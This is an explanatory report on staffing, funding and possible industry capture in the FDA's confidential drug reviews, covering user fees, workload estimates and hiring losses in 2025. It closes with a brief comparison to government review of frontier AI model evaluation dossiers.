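# Reviewer capacity and industry funding in confidential regulatory review, from drug approval to frontier AI

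## Why a confidential review depends on the reviewers

In a confidential regulatory review, a public body judges a product on evidence that the company supplies and the public does not see in full. The best-documented example is drug approval in the United States. Before a company can sell a new medicine there, it must satisfy the federal drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It does this in a marketing application, which is a New Drug Application (NDA) for an ordinary drug or a Biologics License Application (BLA) for a biological product such as a vaccine. All the evidence it submits is called its dossier. Governments have recently begun to examine the most capable AI models in a similar way, using dossiers from the companies that train them, but they have much less practice at it.

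### What the FDA sees and what the public gets

The FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)* page calls an NDA "the drug's whole story", and federal regulation specifies its contents in some detail. Under *§ 314.50 Content and format of an NDA*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a company must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, along with any other relevant information it has from any source, including unpublished papers and trials that it abandoned. Technical sections cover chemistry and manufacturing, animal toxicology, how the drug moves through the human body, clinical trials and statistics, plus microbiology for drugs against infections. The company must also submit tables with the data on each patient in each study, and the individual case form of every patient who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone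 blamed the drug. If the FDA asks for samples, the company must send enough to run every test in the application three times.

Very little of this reaches the public while the review is under way. The disclosure rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) keeps even the existence of an application confidential before approval, unless the company has already announced it. The same rule in the 2011 edition keeps all data in a pending application from the public until the approval letter goes out. The FDA may, at its discretion, release a summary when it consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. More summaries come out once the FDA approves a drug. Each application must contain a summary about as detailed as a medical journal article, which the FDA or the company can use to prepare a public account of the grounds for approval. Readers can follow the argument in such an account,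 but they would need the patient tables to redo the analysis.

Outsiders have learned even less about rejections. The FDA explains a rejection in a complete response letter to the company, and until July 2025 the company largely decided what anyone else learned of it. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies often did not disclose the agency's concerns or its requests for new trials. In the same article, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalls a company that repeatedly said it did not understand why the FDA had rejected its drug. When she obtained the letter and the meeting minutes, the agency's position was clear and consistent in both.

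The FDA then began to publish the letters, with more than 200 in the first batch, but publication has been intermittent. The agency suspended it in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drugmaker, and resumed it in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). By 12 November the disclosures appeared to have stopped again, as Liu reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Part of the problem is legal. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, says that publishing some of the letters breaks the agency's own confidentiality rules, and the FDA has proposed to change those rules, as BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) describes. The law firm also raised a commercial objection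 that is hard to dismiss, arguing in its petition that one published letter had shown the company's competitors how to win approval.

The published rejection letters give some idea of what reviewers catch. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found manufacturing concerns in more than half of these letters and poor product quality, such as impurities or failed stability tests, in 41%. The figures for all rejections may differ. Still, a doctor could not have found an impurity in the factory's product by reading every journal article on the drug.

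### What outsiders have to take on trust

Rival laboratories, sceptical clinicians and graduate students can all find mistakes in a published paper. If a reviewer makes a mistake with a confidential dossier, the people who could catch it are colleagues, supervisors and perhaps an advisory committee working largely from summaries. If they miss it, it may be discovered only after patients take the drug. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey helped protect American families by refusing to approve thalidomide because of her doubts about a file they could not read. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Woodcock and Junod on the FDA's website, describes her refusal and the thousands of cases of severe limb malformation that the drug caused among babies in Europe and Canada.

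So outsiders rely on the agency having enough reviewers, and on those reviewers being skilled and independent. The number of reviewers matters because applications can be very long. In the 1980s they often ran to hundreds of thousands of typewritten pages, according to *A Revolutionary Partnership*, an account of the period by the drug company Genentech. An agency with too few reviewers can take longer, or it can read less and rely on the summary, which the company writes.

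Skill matters partly because reviewers in one discipline cannot replace those in another, as a toxicologist cannot replace a statistician. It also matters because much of a reviewer's power lies in asking for more information, which is of little use unless someone notices that something is missing. The FDA may demand further case forms and tables, and a company that does not answer within 30 days risks a longer review. Reviewers also help decide what a company submits, since it may leave out patient tables if the agency agrees beforehand that the review does not need them.

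Independence is the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. A reviewer with plenty of time and the right training may still prefer one answer because of who funds the agency, where their next job might come from or what the head of the agency wants. The outsider sees a decision and a summary of the reasons, and a well-written summary looks much the same whether or not that preference influenced the decision.

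### How companies came to pay for their own review

For about four decades the FDA opposed charging companies for reviews. Its officials argued that the public should pay because drug law existed to protect the public. By 1983, according to an internal study quoted by Woodcock and Junod, they also worried that companies "paying substantially" for the work would probably gain more sway over how applications were handled, and that the agency might come to depend on the fees for its existence.

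Slow reviews wore down the opposition to user fees. Genentech said new applications waited 25 to 30 months for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* attributes the longer review times to harder science and the agency's shrinking resources. From 1985 the White House proposed fees every year as a substitute for appropriations, the money Congress gives an agency from general taxation. Congress refused every year and restored the money, sometimes so late that FDA employees received letters warning of layoffs.

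Money was only part of the problem. Woodcock and Junod acknowledge that nobody had really managed the review process. A division could put an application aside for months while it waited for another division to finish its part. Companies submitted applications with blank pages for the results of unfinished studies, which started the review clock early. During the AIDS epidemic, protesters carried tombstones outside FDA headquarters, and officials who had learned from thalidomide that caution saves lives also had to consider the deaths that delay caused.

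Gerald Mossinghoff, president of the drug manufacturers' trade association, ended the deadlock. He had previously worked at the Patent Office, which ran entirely on fees. His association set four conditions for its support: the fees had to add to existing appropriations, pay only for the review of drugs and biological products, be reasonable, and be part of a long-term commitment to change the review process. The fees made financial sense for companies because approval one month earlier saved them more than the fee. Senator Ted Kennedy, who had feared that the FDA would become beholden to the industry, also came to support the fees, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in late October 1992.

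A user fee is a payment that the law requires from regulated companies to cover part of a regulator's costs. In exchange for these fees, the FDA promised to clear its backlog and to act within six months on drugs that offered a significant improvement in treatment and within twelve months on the rest. The goal date is the day by which the FDA has promised to act on an application. The FDA's negotiators insisted that the goals were for acting on an application, so a refusal delivered on time also meets the goal. They also resisted the industry's wish to hold individual reviewers accountable for the deadlines.

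According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* white paper, the agency's drug review staff nearly doubled from 1,277 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. One full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year. By 2004, fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

Congress has to renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a commitment letter that sets out what the agency will do with the fees and by when. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, calls this letter the programme's operational blueprint. The current version of the law, PDUFA VII, expires in September 2027, and the proposals for PDUFA VIII are due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

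BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, maintains in *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) that the fees "do not influence or guarantee approval of any specific drug". The design of the goals ensures that the fees don't guarantee approval, but whether they influence it is an empirical question, and BIO has an interest in the answer. In 1983, FDA officials expected fees to have an influence.

### What counts as capture

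This fear is usually called regulatory capture, which means that an industry has caused a lasting shift in its regulator's decisions, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The definition is deliberately strict. A decision that pleases companies does not meet it on its own, because companies and the public often want the same thing. Faster drug reviews in the 1990s, for example, suited both drugmakers and people dying of AIDS.

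Industry's greater access to the FDA is not enough to show capture. The agency's log of the current talks on renewing its user-fee program, on its *PDUFA VIII* page, lists more than fifty sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with patients, consumers and other stakeholders. This imbalance gives companies a real chance to shape the terms on which the agency works, but anyone who alleges capture has to show that the agency's decisions shifted as a result.

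Honest error is the most ordinary alternative explanation. Reviewers with enough time and no stake in the outcome will still misjudge some drugs, for instance because a side effect is too rare to show up in the trials. They will approve some harmful drugs and reject some useful ones. One scandal is therefore weak evidence of capture, while a long run of mistakes that nearly all favour the applicant is stronger evidence.

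Understaffing can look like capture, since tired reviewers miss things, and what they miss usually counts against the product. But understaffing also causes delay, which companies hate. The FDA lost some 3,500 employees in early 2025, and hiring was still slow in late November 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, presents the shortage as a problem for the drug industry. It would be odd to call that capture, unless the industry had lobbied for the shortage. Understaffing can still have the same effect as capture without anyone intending it, because a reviewer who has no time to open the patient tables will tend to accept the company's reading of them.

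Political pressure comes from elected officials and their appointees. In mid-2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, launched a voucher programme that promised very fast reviews to products in line with national priorities, and a council of political appointees oversaw some of those reviews. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relays a Reuters report that by November 2026 the agency had shelved the programme and the council had gone dormant, though an FDA spokesperson said that work under the programme continued. Twelve of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by then. That count doesn't show whether politics changed any decision, because officials had picked the drugs and some may have deserved approval anyway. Vouchers benefit the companies that receive them, so political pressure can favour the same outcome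 as industry pressure and differ only in its source.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More money for reviewers fixes understaffing, but it could make capture more likely if it comes from the industry on terms the industry negotiates.

### The same problem with AI models

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for dangerous abilities. The results and the details of their safeguards make up an evaluation dossier. The public usually gets a version the developer has written for publication, but three public bodies may see more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026, is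 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Anyone who has to set up, fund or judge a body of this kind, whether it reads drug trials or model evaluations, needs answers to the same questions:

- How much work does a dossier make, and how many dossiers arrive in a year?
- Does the body have enough people with the right skills to do that work?
- Who pays for it, and what can the payer ask for in return or take away?
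- What do the deadlines do to the judgement, and does the work get worse as the goal date comes near?
- Taken together, do the decisions lean towards the companies by more than the evidence warrants?

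## Estimating the staff that a drug review needs

The work of reviewing a dossier depends on how many kinds of expert have to read it. For a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved, the agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and then aims to act within ten months. If the drug would be a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, it gets a priority review with a target of six months.

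### One application, from filing to sign-off

A regulatory project manager receives the application and keeps the team to its timetable. During the first 60 days, a reviewer from each discipline checks one part of it, and the FDA can refuse to file the application if too much is missing. The agency uses this power to keep out half-finished applications like those it received in the 1980s. A reviewer who rushes the check may not notice until months later that one trial lacks its follow-up data, and a major amendment that supplies the data can push the goal date back by three months.

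The medical reviewer, usually a physician in the Office of New Drugs, judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Much of this work is examining individual cases. If a company attributes a patient's death to the disease, the reviewer has to read the case form to decide whether the drug is a more likely cause. A reviewer short of time will read the company's table of deaths and accept its explanation.

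A statistician from the Office of Translational Sciences uses the data on each patient to try to reproduce the company's main result, then changes the assumptions behind it. Suppose a fifth of the patients on the drug left a trial because they felt ill. The company may have assumed that these patients would have improved as much as those who stayed. The statistician can assume instead that they did no better than patients on a placebo, and check whether the drug still shows a benefit. This takes much longer than re-running the company's program, which would reproduce the company's assumption and result.

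Toxicologists read the animal studies for damage that the human trials were too short to reveal, such as tumours. Clinical pharmacologists work out how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Trials often exclude people with failing kidneys, so a hurried pharmacologist may not notice that the standard dose is too high for them. Chemists and other specialists in the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality examine how the company makes the drug, how pure it is and how long it keeps. They could overlook an impurity that appears only when the company moves from small trial batches to commercial ones.

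Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials. At the clinics, they compare patients' medical records with what the company reported, and can find invented patients or unreported side effects that a reviewer could not find by reading the dossier. But the sites may be on several continents, and if the team chooses them late, the inspectors may reach only a few.

Around the middle of the review, the whole team meets to compare findings, and the project manager then tells the company about any serious problems. This mid-cycle meeting matters because a problem can look minor to each reviewer separately. For example, a toxicologist may have seen slight liver damage in rats while the medical reviewer has noticed abnormal liver tests in a few patients. If either is behind on the reading, the team may not connect the two findings. Later, at the late-cycle meeting, the team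 and the company discuss unresolved issues. Reviewers have little time to test evidence that arrives after that.

In the last weeks of a review, the team negotiates the label, the official instructions for doctors, with the company. A tired team may accept a vague warning or an overly broad description of the benefit. The FDA also aims to tell the company, six to eight weeks before the goal date, about any further studies it will require after approval. Among applications that it received in fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September, and approved with such requirements, the FDA met this target for 13 of 14 standard reviews and 20 of 26 priority reviews, which are faster, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. Those numbers are small, but they suggest that time is short at the end of a priority review.

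Team leaders and the division's director add their own assessments to the reviewers' reports. For a new molecular entity, the director of the office above the division normally signs the decision. The office director can overrule the reviewers but depends on their reports to know what is in the dossier.

### The year's submissions and the people who handle them

In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 157 original marketing applications. Of these, 75 were for new molecular entities or biological products ("novel applications"), and 82 were for other drugs, such as new versions of approved ones. Companies also sent 280 efficacy supplements, mostly to market an approved drug for a new use, and 3,454 manufacturing supplements, to change how they make an approved drug. These counts leave out some large tasks that have no PDUFA review goal, including reviewing drugs still in trials and monitoring drugs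 already on the market.

According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, 5,153 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on the prescription drug programme in fiscal 2025, at a total cost of $1.76 billion. The Office of New Drugs had about 1,310 of them, the Office of Translational Sciences 600 and the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality 440. The separate centre for biological products had about 1,100. The offices whose main job is to review or inspect had roughly 3,600 FTEs in total. The other 1,500 or so worked in areas such as management, policy, law and computing, so there were about 42 support staff for every 100 people in the reviewing and inspecting offices. The real ratio of support staff to reviewers is higher, because those offices also have their own managers.

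The total was 152 FTEs higher than in fiscal 2024, which is surprising in a year when the FDA lost thousands of employees. This is partly because the FDA counts paid hours over the whole year, including approved leave, so a reviewer who left at the end of June still counts as three-quarters of an FTE. Headquarters gained 123 FTEs and the biologics centre 96, while the drugs centre lost 41 and the inspectorate 30. Most headquarters employees don't record their hours, so the FDA estimates headquarters' share of the programme from average costs, and some of its increase may come from the accounting method.

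Companies submitted 17% more manufacturing supplements than the average for the previous five years. Yet between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the programme's staffing fell from 460 FTEs to 443 in the Office of Pharmaceutical Quality and from 155 to 128 in the office that inspects drug factories. An agency can therefore grow overall while losing staff in the areas where its workload is rising.

### Forecasting the work

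The FDA's forecasts start with time sheets, on which everyone in the centres that review drugs and biological products has to record their hours by activity. The agency adds up the hours staff spent on each type of application over three years and divides by the number of applications. In fiscal 2025 the FDA reported an average of 7,849 hours for a novel application and 2,922 for any other new-drug application, both about 2% more than a year earlier.

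Each year the agency also uses statistical models to predict how many submissions of each kind will arrive. It then converts the prediction into FTEs using the time-sheet data and compares the result with its current staff. Managers lower the figure if they judge that the agency couldn't hire and use the extra people that year. The FDA converts the remaining FTEs into a dollar amount, which it calls the capacity planning adjustment. A Federal Register notice (2025) lists this among the annual changes to the revenue that the fees must raise, alongside adjustments for inflation and hiring.

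Even a correct forecast of a shortage may add almost no staff, because the adjustment can be very small. According to the FDA, it was $23.9 million in fiscal 2024 and $1.5 million in fiscal 2025, about 0.1% of that year's target revenue. By the end of fiscal 2025, the drugs centre had created four reviewer posts for this purpose and filled one. The biologics centre added none.

The method is also partly circular, because time sheets record how long reviewers spent on an application, which may be less than a careful review needs. If an understaffed agency stops reanalysing patient data, its hours per application fall, and its model will then predict that it needs fewer reviewers. Overtime also makes the estimate too low, because the federal definition of an FTE excludes it, so a team that works weekends is counted as smaller than its workload requires. Time sheets can also overstate the need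 if the work is slow or duplicated. One safeguard is to fully staff a few reviews and compare their hours with the average.

### A worked estimate

The basic staffing formula is:

reviewers needed = number of submissions × hours per submission ÷ productive hours per reviewer

The agency does this for each type of submission and adds up the results. The FDA's figure of 2,080 hours per FTE is 52 weeks of 40 hours. Subtracting 11 public holidays, five weeks of leave and sickness, and nearly five weeks of training, staff meetings and administration leaves 1,600 productive hours. The last two deductions are assumptions, and a new body should replace them with figures from its own records.

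| Applications in fiscal 2025 | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel applications | 75 | 7,849 | 588,675 | 368 |
| Other new-drug applications | 82 | 2,922 | 239,604 | 150 |
| Total | 157 | | 828,279 | 518 |

The formula gives 518 reviewers, a tenth of the 5,153 FTEs in the programme. This seems to be both because the hours in the formula are too low and because reviewing new applications is a small part of what the programme does.

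### Checking the estimate against the cost of a review

The FDA publishes an estimate of what a review costs because it has to set a fee for priority review vouchers. Congress created these vouchers to reward companies that win approval for certain drugs, such as treatments for tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases. A company can sell the voucher or use it to get a priority review for another drug. Whoever uses the voucher pays the extra cost of the faster review. The vouchers that Makary launched in 2025 are a separate programme.

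The FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the cost of reviewing 76 novel applications in fiscal 2024 at $290.4 million, an average of $3.82 million each. The total excludes all the work the agency did while the drugs were still in trials.

The cost estimated from time sheets is much lower. In fiscal 2024 a novel application took an average of 7,718 hours, or 3.7 FTEs at 2,080 hours each. At the FDA's average cost of $227,401 per FTE that year, a review cost about $840,000, less than a quarter of the voucher estimate.

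Including the full cost of supporting a reviewer closes some of the gap. The programme's whole budget for fiscal 2024, including contracts, rent and shared services, works out at $354,000 per FTE. Using 1,600 productive hours raises the 3.7 FTEs to 4.8, and adding 42 support staff for every 100 reviewers raises it to almost seven. At $354,000 each, they cost about $2.4 million. That leaves $1.4 million unexplained, and the FDA does not say in the voucher notice which costs its figure includes. The agency may be counting work on resubmitted applications, for example, or staff may record some review work under another heading. Until someone reconciles the two figures, it is safer to treat the time-sheet estimate as a minimum.

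The estimated cost of a priority review is less certain than the average, because the FDA has never tracked it separately. The agency assumes that a priority review costs 1.67 times as much as a standard one, which is the ratio of the ten-month standard timeline to the six-month priority timeline. This gives $2.79 million for a standard review and $4.66 million for a priority one. To support the multiplier, the FDA cites a paper by Ridley, Grabowski and Moe (2006), which gives a range of 1.48 to 2.35. At the ends of that range, a standard review would cost $3.02 million and $2.19 million respectively. The assumption is also questionable, because doing the same work in six months requires more reviewers at once but not necessarily more total hours. A priority review costs more in total only if the shorter deadline creates extra work or requires the agency to keep spare staff.

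The average can also jump from year to year. The voucher fee rose by 89% for fiscal 2025, and Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike* attributes much of the rise to a sharp fall in the number of novel applications the agency assessed, along with higher assessment costs. An agency can't dismiss and rehire specialists as the number of applications changes, so each review looks more expensive in a year with few applications. The estimates also don't rise steadily with inflation. In 2016 the agency estimated the cost of a standard review at about $3.98 million, according to RAPS's *Priority Review Voucher Fees to Decline in FY 2017*, well above the recent $2.79 million. A single year's figure is therefore a poor basis for a budget.

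### Which assumptions change the answer most

Each row below changes one assumption in the estimate of 518 and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 65 novel applications, as in fiscal 2023 | 469 |
| 83 novel applications, as in fiscal 2020 | 557 |
| 1,400 productive hours per reviewer instead of 1,600 | 592 |
| Add support staff, 42 for every 100 reviewers | 735 |
| Add efficacy supplements, at half the hours of an ordinary application | 773 |
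| Raise hours per application by 57%, enough to match the voucher cost | 815 |
| Add meetings and written advice, at 100 hours each | 820 |
| Add meetings and written advice, at 200 hours each | 1,123 |

The number of applications affects the staffing estimate least, although it gets the most attention in forecasting. The estimates for the quietest and busiest of the last six years differ by only about 90 reviewers. A mistake in the hours per application matters far more because it affects every application in every year.

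The largest change comes from advice. Long before a company applies for approval, it asks the FDA which trials would be convincing, which dose to test or whether a planned measure of benefit is acceptable. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 5,187 requests for meetings, 33 for every original application. It scheduled about 2,430 meetings and answered roughly as many requests in writing. Its published averages don't cover the hours that meetings and written answers take, so the 100 and 200 in the table are guesses. If each takes 171 hours on average, advice takes as much work as reviewing all of the year's new applications. A team of 12 would reach 171 hours if each member spent about 14 hours reading the company's questions, discussing them and drafting replies.

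The meeting workload also grows when the agency agrees to offer new kinds of meeting. Under PDUFA VII the FDA introduced two, one for narrow questions and one for very early advice on unusual products. Requests for the two together rose from 505 in fiscal 2023 to 1,090 in fiscal 2025. Some of these replaced requests for older types of meeting, but total meeting requests still rose by 11% between fiscal 2020 and 2025. Original applications went from 156 to 157 over the same period, so a forecast based on applications alone would have missed this growth.

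Cutting advice to companies would free reviewers quickly but could take more of their time later. When the FDA tells a company that its trial is too small, the company can enlarge it. Without that advice, a reviewer has to find the same weakness in the application, and the agency may have to reject the drug and review it again.

The applications, the efficacy supplements, the advice at 200 hours and the support staff together come to about 1,960 FTEs, still less than 40% of the programme. Most of the remaining staff work on drugs in trials, manufacturing changes, safety after approval, policy and research. A new reviewing body without time sheets could base its estimate on the whole programme instead. The FDA has about 33 FTEs for every original application it receives in a year, ten times what the formula gives for reading the applications alone. A body that gave no advice and did not follow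 products after approval would need far fewer.

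## Recruiting and keeping qualified reviewers

The FDA can receive funding for a new reviewer more than a year before that person starts work. It has to find a specialist who will accept government pay, complete the federal hiring process and then train the new reviewer. It also has to hire and train reviewers faster than existing ones leave, and in 2025 it fell far behind.

### Why a vacancy takes so long to fill

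Most federal employees are on a government-wide pay scale, and an experienced physician or statistician can earn more at a drug company. The specialists the FDA needs are also scarce. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the agency told Congress that it had growing needs in biostatistics, genetics, biomedical engineering and health informatics, and that it struggled to compete with private salaries. Shortages differ between disciplines. The drugs centre was gaining medical officers under its former director Patrizia Cavazzoni but still lacked statisticians and inspectors, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Drug Center Medical Officer Hiring ‘Doing Well’*. (Pink Sheet is a trade publication on drug regulation.)

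The FDA doesn't know exactly how long it takes to hire someone. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), which the agency commissioned, gives a range of 5 to 18 months, based on what staff remembered. The consultants couldn't calculate an average because the records are in separate computer systems. The steps the FDA does track are fairly quick. In 2024, for example, the security office cleared candidates in under two weeks on average. Much of the delay seems to come between those steps. Hiring managers said a candidate could wait months for an initial offer.

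Some of the problems were avoidable. The central hiring office sometimes rejected candidates over small differences between their experience and the job description, even though the hiring manager thought they were qualified. Other candidates heard nothing for so long that they assumed the FDA had turned them down and looked elsewhere. The consultants surveyed only people who eventually joined, so they couldn't estimate how many good candidates the agency lost.

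New reviewers then need training, because few people outside the agency and the drug companies have seen a full dossier. A new statistician may know the methods well but have no practice at noticing what a company has left out. New reviewers learn from experienced ones, who then have less time to review applications themselves.

Capacity can therefore fall while the number of staff stays the same. Suppose a division of 20 experienced reviewers loses four and immediately replaces them. If each newcomer does half of a normal workload in the first year and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, the division has the capacity of about 17 experienced reviewers, a drop of 14%. Both fractions are illustrative, and a review body could estimate its own from time sheets.

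### The special pay authority

In December 2016, Congress gave the FDA its own pay and hiring system through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA leaders could set salaries of up to $400,000 and chose 38 occupations for the new system, according to Federal News Network's *FDA developing alternative pay system to resolve recruitment, retention woes*. Congress later extended the system to food and cosmetics staff and some operational posts, according to the FDA's *Title 21* page.

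The authority was slow to have any effect. RAPS (2018), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA made its first two hires under it in early 2018. It also reported that vacancies in the drugs centre had fallen from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017. The authority can't explain that drop, which came before the first hires.

By fiscal 2023 and 2024 the FDA was using the system for most of its new PDUFA hires. Eastern Research Group found that the central office's share of the process took an average of 47 business days in fiscal 2021 and about 26 in fiscal 2024 for most posts. This is good evidence that one stage became faster, but not that the whole process did. Faster hiring also didn't end the shortage. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Expands 'Cures' Hiring Authority To Fill Variety Of Open Positions* described the Office of New Drugs as still "very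 understaffed" while the system was shortening hiring even for technical staff.

Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, warned that the system worsened a divide between "the haves and the have-nots" and could draw employees from other parts of the agency into better-paid posts in the medical centres, according to an article on the website of Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group. A lawyer could get a large rise by moving from the chief counsel's office to the drugs centre, which would leave a vacancy in the counsel's office. The FDA also doesn't normally advertise these posts on the government's main jobs website, so fewer people hear of them.

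The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the health department's use of a neighbouring provision of the Cures Act. The review did not cover the FDA's own pay system, as RAPS noted, so it can't show whether that system works.

### What the hiring targets measure

Since 2017, the commitment letters have included hiring targets. PDUFA VI funded 230 new posts and PDUFA VII funded 352, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII’s Big Commitments*. At the end of PDUFA VI, when the targets were small, the FDA filled all 27 posts due in fiscal 2021 and 2022, though some up to a year late.

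The table shows the record under PDUFA VII, from FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*.

| Fiscal year | Posts to fill | Filled during the year | Filled by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 210 | 151 | 201 |
| 2024 | 79 | 56 | 64 |
| 2025 | 44 | 17 | 17 |
| 2026 | 15 | 0 in the first quarter | 0 |

On these figures, the FDA was usually late but would have come close to its target if hiring had continued. It's much less clear that the targets measure review capacity. The FDA counts an existing employee who moves into one of the posts as a hire, although it says the drugs centre recruits externally as much as it can. The new posts also come with new work. Pink Sheet noted that PDUFA VII funded 53% more posts than its predecessor and that the agreement was 54% longer.

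The biggest weakness of the hiring targets is that they ignore departures. FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* hiring tables show that the two centres had 6,718 employees when PDUFA VII began in October 2022. By the end of December 2025 the FDA had filled 282 of the promised posts, but the centres had 6,010 employees, 708 fewer than at the start. These counts include everyone in the centres, not only reviewers.

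### Whether staff numbers and experience matter

In a 2003 study in *Health Affairs*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared review times for new drugs with the size of the FDA's review staff and the sources of its funding, before and after Congress introduced user fees. Reviews were faster when the staff was larger, and the researchers found no sign that review speed depended on whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

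This supports the view that additional staff, rather than the fees themselves, shortened reviews in the 1990s. But the study is observational, and other things changed in the same period, including the goal dates, the quality of applications and the pressure from AIDS activists. It also measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether a larger staff made fewer mistakes or whether fees made reviewers more lenient.

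In 2007 a subcommittee of the FDA's Science Board, a group of outside advisers, concluded in *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* that the agency's scientific base had eroded and that its workforce lacked the capacity to fulfil its mission. The subcommittee relied on the judgement of experts who had examined the agency's programmes. This was a sensible way to find neglected areas, but the subcommittee had no comparison group and didn't test whether weak science had led to wrong decisions.

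The health department's inspector general surveyed and interviewed drug reviewers for a 2003 report, which concluded that workload was putting growing pressure on the review process. Reviewers know best whether they had time to read the data, but they would also benefit from a lighter workload, and their answers can't show which approvals, if any, would have been decided differently with more time.

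In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to thousands of FDA scientists. Fewer than one in five replied, and many of those complained of interference in their work and inadequate resources, but people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Eastern Research Group's surveys had higher response rates, 38% of staff in the drugs centre and 32% in the biologics centre, but they covered hiring and working conditions rather than the quality of reviews.

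There is reasonable evidence that more staff make reviews faster, and many reviewers have said that too much work makes reviews worse. None of these studies tested the effect on quality directly by comparing the decisions of well-staffed and understaffed teams on similar drugs. A regulator could run a version of this test by asking a second, fully staffed team to repeat a sample of finished reviews.

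### The losses of 2025

Before 2025 the FDA was good at keeping people. Annual attrition was about 5% in both centres in fiscal 2024, lower than at similar federal agencies and in industry, according to Eastern Research Group. Staff said they stayed because they believed in the agency's mission and could work flexibly. Departures to industry raise questions about independence as well as staffing, but retirement was more common. Of the 634 people who left the FDA in fiscal 2023, 239 retired and 184 went to the private sector, according to RAPS.

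The consultants stopped collecting data in January 2025, just as the new administration froze hiring and ordered federal employees back to the office. They warned that departures would probably rise substantially. In fiscal 2025 the drugs centre shrank by 18%, from 6,044 employees to 4,951, and the biologics centre by 16%, from 1,373 to 1,149. Between January and September, 1,431 people left the two centres and 53 joined. *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) linked the losses to the administration's drive to shrink the federal government.

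User fees did not protect the agency from this. In 2017 the White House allowed the FDA to hire some staff for work under the Cures Act and the user-fee programmes despite a federal hiring freeze (Pink Sheet, *The Freeze Thaws*, 2017). But in 2025 an executive order prevented the agency from advertising posts to outside candidates, even for jobs it had promised the industry it would fill.

The drugs centre grew by 86% between fiscal 2010 and 2024, according to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news and analysis service. After losing 18% of its staff, it would still have been about 50% larger than in 2010. Supporters of the cuts can cite this growth, but AgencyIQ also attributes some of the FDA's growth to new responsibilities from Congress, which the cuts left in place.

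The decline continued into fiscal 2026. In the last three months of 2025 the two centres gained 55 people and lost 145. The drugs centre hired more in the following quarter but still lost more people than it gained, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

The FDA also lost many of its leaders. Peter Marks, the long-serving head of the biologics centre, left in the spring of 2025. George Tidmarsh resigned as head of the drugs centre that November, and his replacement, Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement within weeks. Makary and Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, both left in the spring of 2026. The departures affected companies most when the advice they received changed. BioSpace reported that the FDA reversed some guidance given under earlier leaders, and that some recommendations changed again after Makary and Prasad left. This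 was particularly hard on small companies working on rare diseases, which may be able to afford only one trial and have to design it years before anyone reviews the results.

### Effects on deadlines and quality

When the health department announced the layoffs in March 2025, it said that they would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. But the FDA wrote in its performance report for that year that unusually high attrition had reduced its review capacity and that, although the remaining staff tried to absorb the work, "not all reviews could be done on-time".

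The agency's performance on its main deadlines fell only slightly. It had met all ten of its review goals for fiscal 2024 submissions, and by the end of September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal 2025. It had been on time with every novel application it had finished. The two goals it was missing covered so few submissions that one late review was enough to bring either below the 90% target.

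The FDA was also one percentage point short of its goal for answering companies whose trials it had stopped, and it was missing its goal for reviewing plans to test whether people can use a product correctly. It attributed both misses partly to the loss of staff. It missed several meeting goals too, but those are weak evidence that the cuts did harm, because it had missed meeting goals the year before and its performance on meetings improved in 2025.

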